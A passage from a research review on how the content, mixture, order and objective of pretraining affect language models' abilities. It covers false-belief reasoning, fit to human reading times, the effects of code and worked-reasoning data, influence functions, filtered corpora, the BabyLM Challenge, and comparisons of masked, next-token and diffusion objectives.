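Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the bias to the verb. People tend to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and "Alex knows" otherwise, so a model can learn from ordinary text to expect a mistaken belief after "thinks". To test this, they recorded the instruction-tuned 7B model's internal activity on pairs of passages that differed only in the final wording, and calculated the average difference. Accuracy rose when they added this difference to the model's activity during false-belief passages with "goes to get", and when they subtracted it during true-belief passages with "thinks". This is good evidence that the verb itself affects the answer, and isn't just correlated with something else that does.

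Contamination is unlikely to explain the results, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the parts of OLMo 2's training data most likely to contain the passages and found no copies. But the training data probably includes many other stories in the same format, so the researchers suggest training a model without such stories to see whether the bias remains.

### Stress tests of the 13B model

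Rivière and colleagues found the same effect of "thinks", and then looked for other weaknesses in the 13B model. In one set of tests, they asked about the character who moved the object. In Sean's story this is Anna, who always knows where the book is. With "thinks" in the last sentence, the model still tended to favour the original location. This tendency was stronger when Sean had not seen the move, although his knowledge doesn't affect what Anna believes. In their regression, the verb changed the odds about ninefold and Sean's knowledge about two and a half times.

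They also added four simpler questions to each passage, which made 768 new items. The questions asked where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location and who moved it. The model generally answered the location questions correctly earlier in training than the false-belief ones, and more often. It also learned to say who had moved the object. But when asked who had put it in its first location, it kept naming the character who later moved it, and rewording the questions made no difference.

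The order of learning makes sense, because knowing where an object is should come before knowing what somebody believes about it. But a model that understood the story should also know who put the book in the box. A rising false-belief score during training is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning to reason about beliefs in general. Studies that vary model size or the number of training tokens should include control questions about other facts in the story at every checkpoint.

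Models learn some abilities from far less text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 7B model on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. Its score passed 80% within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion, about as many as Pythia was trained on, to stay above chance on false-belief passages. Scores on these passages also varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, so averaging several neighbouring checkpoints is safer than relying on one. In the BabyLM Challenge, the best models came within a few percentage points of people on judgments of grammar after training on only 100 million words.

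### A window of development

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, asked whether models acquire abilities along the same path as children. They tested 1,232 Pythia checkpoints on four kinds of task, using 154 checkpoints for each of eight model sizes.

Two of the tasks have right answers: BLiMP and a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the model completes a pattern of number triplets. The other two measure how closely models resemble people. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, so the researchers checked whether the network represents close numbers more similarly. People also find a sparrow a more typical bird than a penguin, so the researchers checked whether a model's probabilities follow the same ranking.

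On all four, most of the improvement came between 100 million and 20 billion tokens, regardless of model size. Shah and colleagues call this a window of maximal alignment with human development. They say that training after this window serves the engineering goal of lowering the loss but no longer makes models more like people.

This describes the two measures of likeness better than the two of accuracy. The number and typicality measures became unstable after the window. BLiMP and Raven's scores rose fastest within the window, on a logarithmic scale of tokens, but kept rising after it. Model size also affected the measures differently. The smallest of the eight models solved 19% of the Raven's problems at the end of training and the largest solved 76%, while the number measure showed no clear trend with size.

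The comparison with children is also loose. The models learned grammar mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens and pattern reasoning between 1 and 20 billion, which is roughly the order in which children acquire them. However, 250 million tokens is already about as much language as a 12-year-old has heard. Every Pythia model also saw the training text in the same order, which may have affected the timing.

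### When better prediction fits people less well

After a certain point, improving a language model can make it less like people, even though correct answers remain correct. Suppose readers give the word that actually comes next a 10% chance. As training raises the model's probability for that word from 0.1% to 10% and then to 80%, its predictions keep improving, but they match the readers' best at 10%.

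Reading times show this pattern. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability a language model gives the word in its context. People generally read words with high surprisal more slowly. To score a model, researchers predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the predictions improve.

*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* tested over two dozen models with different designs and amounts of training text, and found that models that predicted text better generally also predicted reading times better. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, found the same in English but not in Japanese. For each language, they trained three network designs on three amounts of text, using three random seeds and saving each model at four points in training. This separates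 the effect of the amount of distinct text from that of training length. In Japanese, the fit to reading times improved as perplexity fell to about 400, then got worse as it fell further, and models trained for only 1,000 updates did best. However, the Japanese data had only 6,009 reading measurements, compared with 214,955 in English.

Oh and Schuler found that English shows a similar reversal with more training. They tested how well Pythia models predicted the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. For most of the models, the fit was best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By 300 billion tokens, the fit was worse, and larger models fit worse than smaller ones. The effect of size therefore depends on the number of tokens, as it does in the false-belief task, but in the opposite direction.

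However, when Oh and Schuler trained eight more models, the largest the same size as the smallest Pythia, the very smallest fitted reading times poorly even after enough training. Models of all sizes fell on a single curve relating perplexity to fit. At equal perplexity, size seemed to make no further difference, so model size and the amount of training text probably affect the fit mainly through how well the model predicts text.

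*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size (2024)* attributes the reversal to large, well-trained models being too good at predicting rare words. A model trained on thousands of articles about a subject may easily predict a technical term that would slow most readers down. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal (2025)* found the same reversal after filtering the passages out of the training data, which suggests that it isn't caused by models memorising them.

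*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which leaves little time to use the whole context. In three model families, the checkpoints whose predictions were closest to these simple statistics also fitted English reading times best. This correlation between checkpoints doesn't prove that the simple statistics are the cause, but it explains why the fit peaks early in training, since models learn these statistics first.

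*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, the study of Chinese reading mentioned earlier, suggests that the reversal depends on what people read. Like Pythia's, its models come in several sizes trained on the same text, in this case five sizes and 30 billion tokens. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time, measured by the gain in log-likelihood and averaged over later checkpoints. The rows come from datasets of different sizes, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

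| Text that people read | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The fit kept improving with model size for the novel, but peaked at 160 million parameters for the news reports and at 70 million for the Wikipedia-style passages. Models closer to simple word statistics tended to fit better for the last two, but not for the novel. The datasets also had different readers, so genre is only one possible reason for the difference.

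The choice of human measure matters as much as the choice of text. Michaelov and Levy note that stronger models trained on more data predict reading times worse but some other measures of language processing better. Larger models also seem to predict brain imaging data worse, at least in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly (2025)*. On the false-belief passages, by contrast, larger models in the 41-model comparison were both more accurate and more like people.

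## Varying what the training text contains

The shares of web pages, code, books and other text in a corpus add up to 100%, so raising one share lowers at least one other. Suppose a corpus is 80% web pages and 20% books, and a researcher wants 25% of it to be code. Shrinking both sources in proportion leaves 60% web pages and 15% books, while shrinking only the web pages leaves 55% web pages and 20% books. If the researcher shrinks both sources and the model then scores lower on a test about stories, the added code may have caused the drop, but so may the smaller share of books.

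### Replacement and addition

The researcher also has to decide what happens to the total. In a budget of 20 billion tokens, 25% code leaves 15 billion tokens of other text, so this design tests replacement. The researcher can instead keep all 20 billion tokens of text and add code until it makes up 25% of the corpus, which tests addition. If m is the share of code, the total is then

D = D_text / (1 − m)

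which is 20/0.75, or about 26.7 billion tokens. The total doubles at 50% code and grows tenfold at 90%.

| Model | Other text | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 20 billion | 0 | 20 billion |
| Replacement | 15 billion | 5 billion | 20 billion |
| Addition | 20 billion | 6.7 billion | 26.7 billion |
| Text only, longer training | 26.7 billion | 0 | 26.7 billion |

Replacing text with code holds compute fixed but removes some of the text, so a lower score could come from the code or from the missing text. Adding code keeps all the text but trains the model for a third longer, so a higher score could come from the extra training. A text-only model trained on 26.7 billion tokens controls for the extra training, but comparing it with the model that had code added is another replacement test, because that model has code in place of 6.7 billion tokens of text.

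Using both designs is most helpful when an effect appears even in the design that makes it less likely. If adding code lowers a score even when all the text stays in, the cause can't be missing text. Replacing text with code keeps training the same length, so a higher score in that design can't come from longer training.

### Experiments with code

Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. CogBench's regression on released models found no such effect, but only three of its models counted as code models. In an early experiment, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that code helps, as described in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* However, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) report in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the one without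 on about 26.5 billion. The extra training could account for some of the gain.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of replacing text with code. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% code. The model with 25% code did best on a set of reasoning benchmarks, scoring 3.4% higher than the one without code. Reasoning scores held up to 75% code, but at 100% they were 18.3% below the text-only model's. World knowledge was already 3.4% lower at 25% code, and it was 31% lower at 75% and 86% lower at 100%.

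These percentages are relative, so if the text-only model averaged 50% on the reasoning tests, a gain of 3.4% would be 1.7 percentage points. With one model for each share of code, a gain that small could easily be due to the random seed, but the loss of knowledge is much too large to be explained that way.

The order of the text seems to matter as well. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 400 billion tokens of half code and half text, and it beat a text-only model on reasoning by 3.2%. They trained another on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of text with 10% code. It beat the text-only model by 8.8%, although its overall share of code (55%) was close to that of the half-code model. Elsewhere the paper reports a gap of 2.9% between these two models, while the figures above imply about 5%, but in both cases the model trained on code first did better.

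The type of code also matters. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the code with computer-generated Python problems that had verified solutions raised reasoning scores by 9%.

Petty and colleagues tested both replacing text with code and adding code to text, using models with 374 million parameters and five seeds for each mixture. When replacing text, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code to as much as 90%. When adding code, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and raised the share of code to as much as 50%, which doubled the total. They also trained text-only models on matching totals.

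In one test by Petty and colleagues, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that records who did what to what. The test sentences combine familiar pieces in new ways. On the harder combinations in a simplified version of this test, a line fitted to the scores rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code under replacement, and by 16.5 under addition. That is about 4 points for a corpus with 25% code. Code might only have taught the models to write tidier formulas, so Petty and colleagues checked whether the parentheses balanced. Code had little effect on this, which suggests that it helped the models work out who did what. Code also improved multi-digit arithmetic, though under replacement the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code.

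Models trained on more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones and at answering questions about general knowledge, shared word parts and what a speaker is implying. They were worse even under addition, when they had all the original text and more training, so missing text can't explain the harm. Petty and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of natural language weakens the tendencies a model needs for language tasks.

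They also fitted a line relating performance to code share for every non-programming task in BIG-Bench, and compared the slopes with those from randomly shuffled code shares. On multiple-choice tasks under replacement, the slopes varied more between tasks than chance would explain (p = 0.0002), and the most improved tasks gained more than expected by chance (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly from that of the shuffled data. A study of whether code improves "reasoning" could therefore reach either answer, depending on which tasks it used.

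### Single facts and worked reasoning

Developers now also include written-out reasoning in pretraining data. This raises a similar question of balance, because each token of reasoning takes the place of a token of plain facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, designed an experiment that separates knowing a fact from being able to use it.

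A reasoning trace might combine two invented facts, that Ana's manager is Ben and that Ben's neighbour is Carla, to work out that Carla lives next to Ana's manager. In the experiment, the training data includes every fact on its own, but some facts never appear in a trace. The model is then tested on questions that require at least one fact that never appeared in a trace. If it fails, the reason isn't that the fact was missing from its training data.

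Huang and colleagues first tried this with a one-layer network in an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. Mixtures of single facts and traces worked better than either alone. The best share of single facts generally rose with the length of the chains. Their explanation is that longer traces use up more of the budget, so it becomes more important to cover the facts in other ways. The best share generally fell as they kept more facts out of the traces.

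For a simplified linear version of the network, they proved that in a large world the best weight on single facts is close to

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

where L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in a trace. With half the facts left out of the traces, the best weight is 50% for two steps, 58% for four and 62% for eight. With four steps and three quarters of the facts left out, it is 50% again. The formula always gives a weight between one third and two thirds, so in this setting an even split is never far off.

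They then trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of real text, varying the balance between web pages about mathematics and a collection of worked solutions. They measured the loss on solutions to GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The table adds the number of passes over the worked solutions, calculated from the collection's size of 277 million tokens.

| Share of worked solutions | Passes over them | Loss on GSM8K |
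|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A small share of worked solutions clearly helps, though the difference between 10% and 20% is too small to show which is better. The rise beyond 20% is harder to interpret, because a larger share also means more repetition. The model trained only on worked solutions had a training loss of 0.2, a sign that it had largely memorised them. Some of the improvement at 10% may come from familiarity with the format, since worked solutions look more like GSM8K answers than web pages do.

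This problem affects any source that is in short supply. The source's share of the training text times the total number of training tokens equals the number of passes over the source times the number of distinct tokens in it. A researcher who wants 7.2 passes at both 10% and 20% has to use only half the collection at 10%, which changes the variety of problems instead of the number of passes.

Adding text runs into the same limit when no new text is available. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, note that the benefit of repeating a corpus usually shrinks after about four passes. They trained a second model to rewrite the documents faithfully in other words and formats. Matching the performance of models trained with this text would have taken 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as matching that of models trained with plain repetition.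 Rewriting can therefore stretch a scarce source, but a study that uses it changes the style of the text as well as the amount.

Huang and colleagues also varied when the worked solutions first appeared in training, keeping them at 20% of all tokens. The loss was 1.744 when they were included from the start and 1.853 when the first 6,000 of 10,000 steps used only web pages. It rose to 2.411 with a delay of 8,000 steps, but the last 2,000 steps of that run contained only worked solutions, which may explain the increase as much as the delay does.

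### A warm-up without any language

A very small part of the training data can have a specific effect if it comes first. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, began training with sequences of abstract symbols, which made up about 1% of the pretraining tokens. The sequences describe a stack, a kind of memory that always removes the newest item first. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack holds A and C, and the model has to predict these contents. Training then continued on ordinary web text.

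The models had 135 or 360 million parameters. After pretraining, Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned them on questions that need several facts and scored the overlap between each model's answer and the correct one (F1, on a scale from 0 to 100). The warm-up raised the smaller model's score on one such test, MuSiQue, by 3.9 points, averaged over three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds. On another test, the larger model hardly improved.

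The gains came from questions in which one step depends on another, such as finding the composer of an opera and then the composer's birthplace. Questions that compare two separate facts, such as which of two films is older, showed no consistent gain. The loss on ordinary text was about the same with and without the warm-up, and slightly worse with it in the larger model, so a researcher who compared corpora by loss alone would have missed the effect.

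Shinnick and colleagues also ran a control that makes this result more convincing than most. They kept the same sequences but treated the memory as a queue, so that removing an item takes the oldest one. The example above then leaves B and C. Models that started with the queue did worse on the question-answering tests than models with no warm-up, so the benefit doesn't come merely from practising on symbols before seeing language. It is unclear why two similar tasks have such different effects.

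The timing of the stack training mattered just as much. The gains were smaller when it came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through pretraining, and there were none on average when it came at the end. All these models trained on the same material in different orders, so a study that reports only the share of each source leaves out the order, which can change the result.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

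Instead of changing the text and looking at the answers, researchers can start from an answer and ask which documents made it more likely. The exact method would be to remove one document, train again and compare, but nobody can do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. The influence of a document x on an answer is roughly

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

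where θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log probability of the answer, and L is the loss on the document. The gradients ∇f and ∇L give the change in each when the parameters move slightly, and H describes how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. The score is high if the changes that lower the loss on the document also make the answer more probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

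Ruis and colleagues found the answer to a factual question among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the 7B model and 30% of the time for the 35B model. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer there only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in lower-ranked documents in the sample.

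Documents that show a method ranked high in influence for mathematics questions. For questions about the slope of a line, explanations or programs for calculating slopes were among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions in the 7B model and all 20 in the 35B. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed. This is good evidence that the models learned a procedure from many examples instead of recalling each answer.

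Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of 5 million documents, because ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining. The models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and describe their results as evidence rather than proof. Their scores also cover only part of the network and exclude the text used in fine-tuning.

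More importantly, influence scores don't show what would happen if a whole kind of text were missing. If 1,000 web pages explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each may get a low score, but removing all of them might destroy the ability. Similarly, code was overrepresented both among the documents that made correct reasoning more probable and among those that made it less probable. It's impossible to tell from these scores whether more code would help on balance without training another model.

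### Removing one kind of sentence

Filtered-corpus training tests whether a model can learn a pattern without seeing examples of it. Researchers delete every sentence that contains the pattern and train the model on the rest. Patil and colleagues (2024) used the method for 15 patterns of English grammar and found that models could still learn them. The remaining text must therefore contain indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the pattern but help a model learn it.

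The method suits an old question about how children learn grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Simple questions such as "Is the dog hungry?" don't show whether the rule concerns the first "is" or the one in the main clause. Warstadt (2023) described an experiment that trains models with and without direct evidence for this rule, on four corpus sizes (1 million to 1 billion words) and on written and spoken language. Three runs of each combination make 48 models. This is one of the few factorial designs in research on training data, and it can show whether direct evidence matters more when text is scarce. However, Warstadt discarded failed runs, which could hide cases where models learn the rule with only some random seeds.

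In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined filtering with influence functions. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and ranked the sentences by their influence on each of the same 15 patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) and trained again. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies.

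Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, ranging from 3 to 44. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't just generally useful.

The influential training sentences often shared part of the structure being tested. For example, one test was the choice between "themselves" and "itself" after a subject that contains another clause. One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has the right kind of pronoun but no extra clause. Sentences that shared only vocabulary with the test had less influence.

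A high test score on a pattern didn't guarantee that the models would still handle it well after sentences were removed from the training text. The models got 82% of the items about the word "only" right, but removing the influential sentences lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. For patterns that the models had barely learned, the drop in score may reflect the test's sentence templates more than grammar.

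Dai and colleagues stress that a successful check of this kind doesn't mean that influence scores predict how much accuracy will fall. The check also took a lot of compute. They trained 270 models, using about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model was tiny by current standards. They also didn't check a sample of the remaining sentences by hand, so their filters may have let some direct evidence through.

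### A fixed number of words

The BabyLM Challenge controls data more simply, by giving every team the same small amount of training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), the challenge is meant to make training more efficient and model results more relevant to people.

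The English tracks in 2026 also limit total exposure, to 100 million words for the smaller corpus and 1 billion for the larger. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which still counts as one article but uses ten thousand words of exposure. Rewritten text must also be counted. These limits make it much easier to distinguish better learning from more repetition.

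The challenge's word limits do not fix compute, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so a team can still use a much larger network. Many teams also change the training objective, so researchers can't use the ranking to separate the effects of these choices. The challenge's rules are more useful here than its ranking, because a researcher can adopt the word limits, keep one network and one objective, and vary only the kinds of text.

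### Few psychological tests

The experiments in this section mostly measured performance on benchmarks, grammar, mathematics and question answering, and almost none used a psychological test. The nearest exceptions are in BabyLM, which in 2025 ranked entries separately on how closely they resembled people, but the entries differ in much more than their training data. *Beyond Static and Linear*, the study of reading times mentioned earlier, varied both the size and the composition of its corpora at once.

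No controlled experiment has yet shown whether novels help a model reason about beliefs, or whether code makes it more prone to the errors that people make on trick questions. In the research on code, the effects varied too much between tasks to give much basis for a guess.

Part of the difficulty is a floor effect, because small models would probably fail the false-belief test with any training corpus. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters needed at least 300 billion training tokens to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. By the usual formula, training it that far takes about 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 40 times as many as training one of Petty and colleagues' models on 132 billion tokens.

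Reading times don't have this problem. In English, most Pythia models fitted them best after training on only about 2 billion tokens, so a researcher could train small models on equal amounts of fiction and news and test each model against reading times for both kinds of text. DataDecide, a public suite of small models trained on different corpora, would allow some tests of this kind without new training.

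Kouwenhoven and colleagues proposed the most direct experiment for beliefs, which is to train a model without stories in the false-belief format. The same number of other stories, of similar length and vocabulary, should be removed from the control model's training text. Otherwise, a lower score might only reflect training on less fiction.

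## Varying the pretraining objective

A researcher can also keep the text fixed and change what the network has to predict. Next-token prediction is only one way to turn a sentence into a training example. The example in the table is a sentence from the false-belief task, with each word counted as one token and hidden tokens shown as squares.

| Objective | What the network receives | What it has to predict |
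|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Sean thinks the book is in the | box |
| Multi-token prediction | Sean thinks the | book, is, in |
| Masked prediction | Sean □ the book is in the □ | thinks, box |
| Span corruption | Sean thinks □ in the box | the book is |
| Diffusion | □ thinks □ □ is □ the □ | Sean, the, book, in, box |

Next-token training predicts each token from the ones before it, so one pass over an eight-word sentence gives seven predictions if each word is one token. Multi-token prediction also works from left to right, but the network predicts several coming tokens at each position. Masked prediction hides a set share of the tokens, often between 15% and 50%, and the network predicts them using the words on both sides. Span corruption replaces a whole run of tokens with a single marker, so the network also has to work out how many are missing.

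Diffusion training hides a random share of the tokens in each example, which may be 5% in one and 95% in the next. A trained diffusion model can therefore start from an all-blank draft and fill it in over a few rounds. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that a next-token model instead needs one step for every token.

The loss for masked prediction is

L = −(1/m) × Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

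where the sum runs over the m hidden tokens. If the network gives "thinks" a probability of 0.1 and "box" 0.4 (invented numbers), the negative logarithms are 2.30 and 0.92, and the loss is 1.61. This isn't comparable with a next-token loss of 1.61, because the network could use the words after "thinks" to guess it.

The diffusion loss divides by r, the share of tokens hidden, instead of by m. With two of eight tokens hidden, r is 0.25 and each prediction counts four times, so the two together count as much as eight predictions, one for each token in the sentence. The average of this loss over many random choices of hidden tokens is an upper limit on the negative log probability of the text, which researchers can compare with the next-token loss.

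### What a fair comparison has to match

Changing the objective usually also changes the attention pattern, which is the set of positions the network can use when it processes a token. A next-token model can use only earlier positions, since otherwise it could copy the answer from the next position. A masked model normally uses the whole sentence. Engineers call a network that uses only earlier tokens a decoder, and one that uses tokens on both sides an encoder. An encoder-decoder processes the input with an encoder and writes the output with a decoder.

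Objectives also differ in the share of training tokens that count toward the loss. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained every model on 168 billion tokens. All of them counted toward the loss in next-token training, but only about 18%, or 30 billion, did in span corruption. Span corruption would have needed about five and a half times as much text to match next-token training on this count.

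It is also hard to give both kinds of model the same test. A next-token model can continue a prompt, and multiplying its probabilities for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. A masked model can't do either directly. A researcher can still end a false-belief passage with a blank and compare the probabilities of "box" and "basket", but one blank holds one token, so both answers have to be single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

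Equal data means the same documents in the same order, for the same number of passes, but the number of scored tokens still differs between objectives. Equal compute means that each design uses the same number of operations, which may require models of different sizes. In the 2022 study, the encoder-decoders had 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion, but the two designs took similar amounts of compute to train because each token passes through only about half of an encoder-decoder's parameters.

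Equal tuning means putting the same effort into finding good settings for each objective, including settings that only one has, such as the share of tokens to hide. Studies neglect this condition most often. Most of the studies described below used the same learning rate for every objective, although it may have suited one better than another.

### Five objectives for one network

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, asked whether an objective has to make linguistic sense to teach a network about language. They trained encoders in three sizes on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each one on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the average scores for the largest and smallest networks:

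| Pretraining task | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the hidden word | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Find words that are shuffled or replaced | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Predict the hidden word's first character | 76.7 | 72.6 |
| Predict a number computed from its characters | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Predict a random label | 56.4 | 68.1 |

They also tested how well a simple classifier could recover grammatical features from the largest network's internal activity. Its accuracy in identifying whether the subject was singular or plural was 87.4% after word prediction and 89.1% after number prediction. Across nine such features, the objectives that make linguistic sense had no clear advantage over the others.

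The first-letter and number objectives still reward learning about words, though. The number is the remainder when the sum of the hidden word's character codes is divided by 5, so a network can predict it only by narrowing down what the word could be. These two objectives wouldn't penalise a network for confusing "box" with "basket", which share a first letter and a remainder, but they would penalise many other mistakes. Predicting random labels is the only objective that doesn't reward learning about words, and in the largest network it did far worse than the rest.

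Alajrami and Aletras speculate that data and model size matter more than the objective, but they didn't vary the data, and their results on size don't support the claim. With word prediction, the largest network scored 5.1 points higher than the smallest, which is close to the 4.6-point gap between word and number prediction in the largest network.

### Masked against next-token training

Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study that partly separates the objective from the attention pattern. Straight after pretraining, they compared only models trained to continue text, because masked models can't answer prompts well without further training. On a collection of about 30 tasks where guessing scores 32.9%, the ordinary next-token decoder scored 44.2%, a decoder that could use context on both sides of each token within the prompt scored 43.5%, and an encoder-decoder scored 39.9%.

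After all the models were finetuned on many tasks written as prompts, the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption did best. Its advantage came from an interaction between architecture and objective, because an encoder-decoder trained to continue text was among the worst, and span corruption also did badly in a decoder that could use only earlier tokens.

A further experiment compared three decoders, each pretrained on 219 billion tokens and then given the same training on prompts. One used next-token prediction and left-to-right attention throughout. Another switched to two-sided attention for the training on prompts, which made no meaningful difference. The third used span corruption with two-sided attention for its last 51 billion pretraining tokens, and it did best. Two-sided attention therefore helped only when the model had also used it in pretraining.

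Two studies from 2025 compare masked and next-token training in closely matched pairs of models. For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same text in the same order for every model, and 100 billion tokens for most. They then fine-tuned the models to classify sentences, label names in text, find answers in a passage and retrieve documents, with six learning rates and five seeds for each model and dataset.

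Masked training generally did better than next-token training, with the largest lead in finding answers. But next-token training was ahead at finding answers and classifying sentences for roughly the first 24 billion tokens, and it stayed ahead at labelling names until the end. A study with a smaller training budget could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion. No single share of hidden tokens was best for every task and model size.

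The other study, *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), produced the Ettin suite, which pairs encoders with decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, with the same settings, and differ only in objective and attention pattern. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 88.2% for the decoder with 400 million. Decoders did much better on most tasks that involve continuing text.

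Even among those tasks there were exceptions. On the school science questions in ARC, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 35.6% and the decoder scored 33.6%. At 1 billion parameters, Weller and colleagues compared the decoder with an encoder they trained further on next-token prediction. On a version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the converted encoder scored 37.0% and the decoder 27.0%. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the converted encoder scored 18.9% and the decoder 32.0%. The decoder's MMLU score is so close to the 25% expected from guessing that it may reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format.

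The two studies also seem to disagree about combining objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results from next-token training followed by masked training than from masked training alone. Weller and colleagues found that a decoder with later masked training still performed worse than a pure encoder. They suggest that the earlier study used too little text, at 100 billion tokens, which would favour next-token training because the model learns from every token. The difference in the share of masked training is at least as good an explanation. It was 75% of the total in the earlier study's most reliable mixture, but only about 2.5% for most of the converted Ettin decoders.

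### Hybrids in the BabyLM Challenge

Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, trained one network on both masked and next-token prediction. Their network predicts a hidden token from the position before it, as in next-token prediction, so only the input and the attention pattern differ between the two objectives. Their model, GPT-BERT, won the text tracks of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that a hybrid of this kind outperformed the other approaches.

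Their comparison of mixtures is more informative than the ranking because it keeps the network and the corpus fixed. When the models were tested with two-sided attention, replacing 6.25% of the next-token training with masked training raised the score on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, by 4.2 points. Much of this gain is unsurprising, since the pure next-token model had never used two-sided attention. Mixtures with mostly masked training did best in this test. When the models could attend only to earlier tokens, the best mixtures had one to three times as much masked training as next-token training.

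A hybrid objective is not a safe default. Results also depended on the test in a Chinese version of the challenge, where the evaluation used two-sided attention throughout and encoders made up 13 of the 18 ranked entries. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that adding next-token training in the style of GPT-BERT lowered the top team's score. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* notes that in the 2025 English challenge, a purely masked model that adjusts its masking during training won the ranking on language tasks for the smaller corpus.

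### Diffusion and repeated text

In earlier studies, which used each piece of text only once, diffusion needed about 16 times as much compute as next-token training to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each type on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes over the text.

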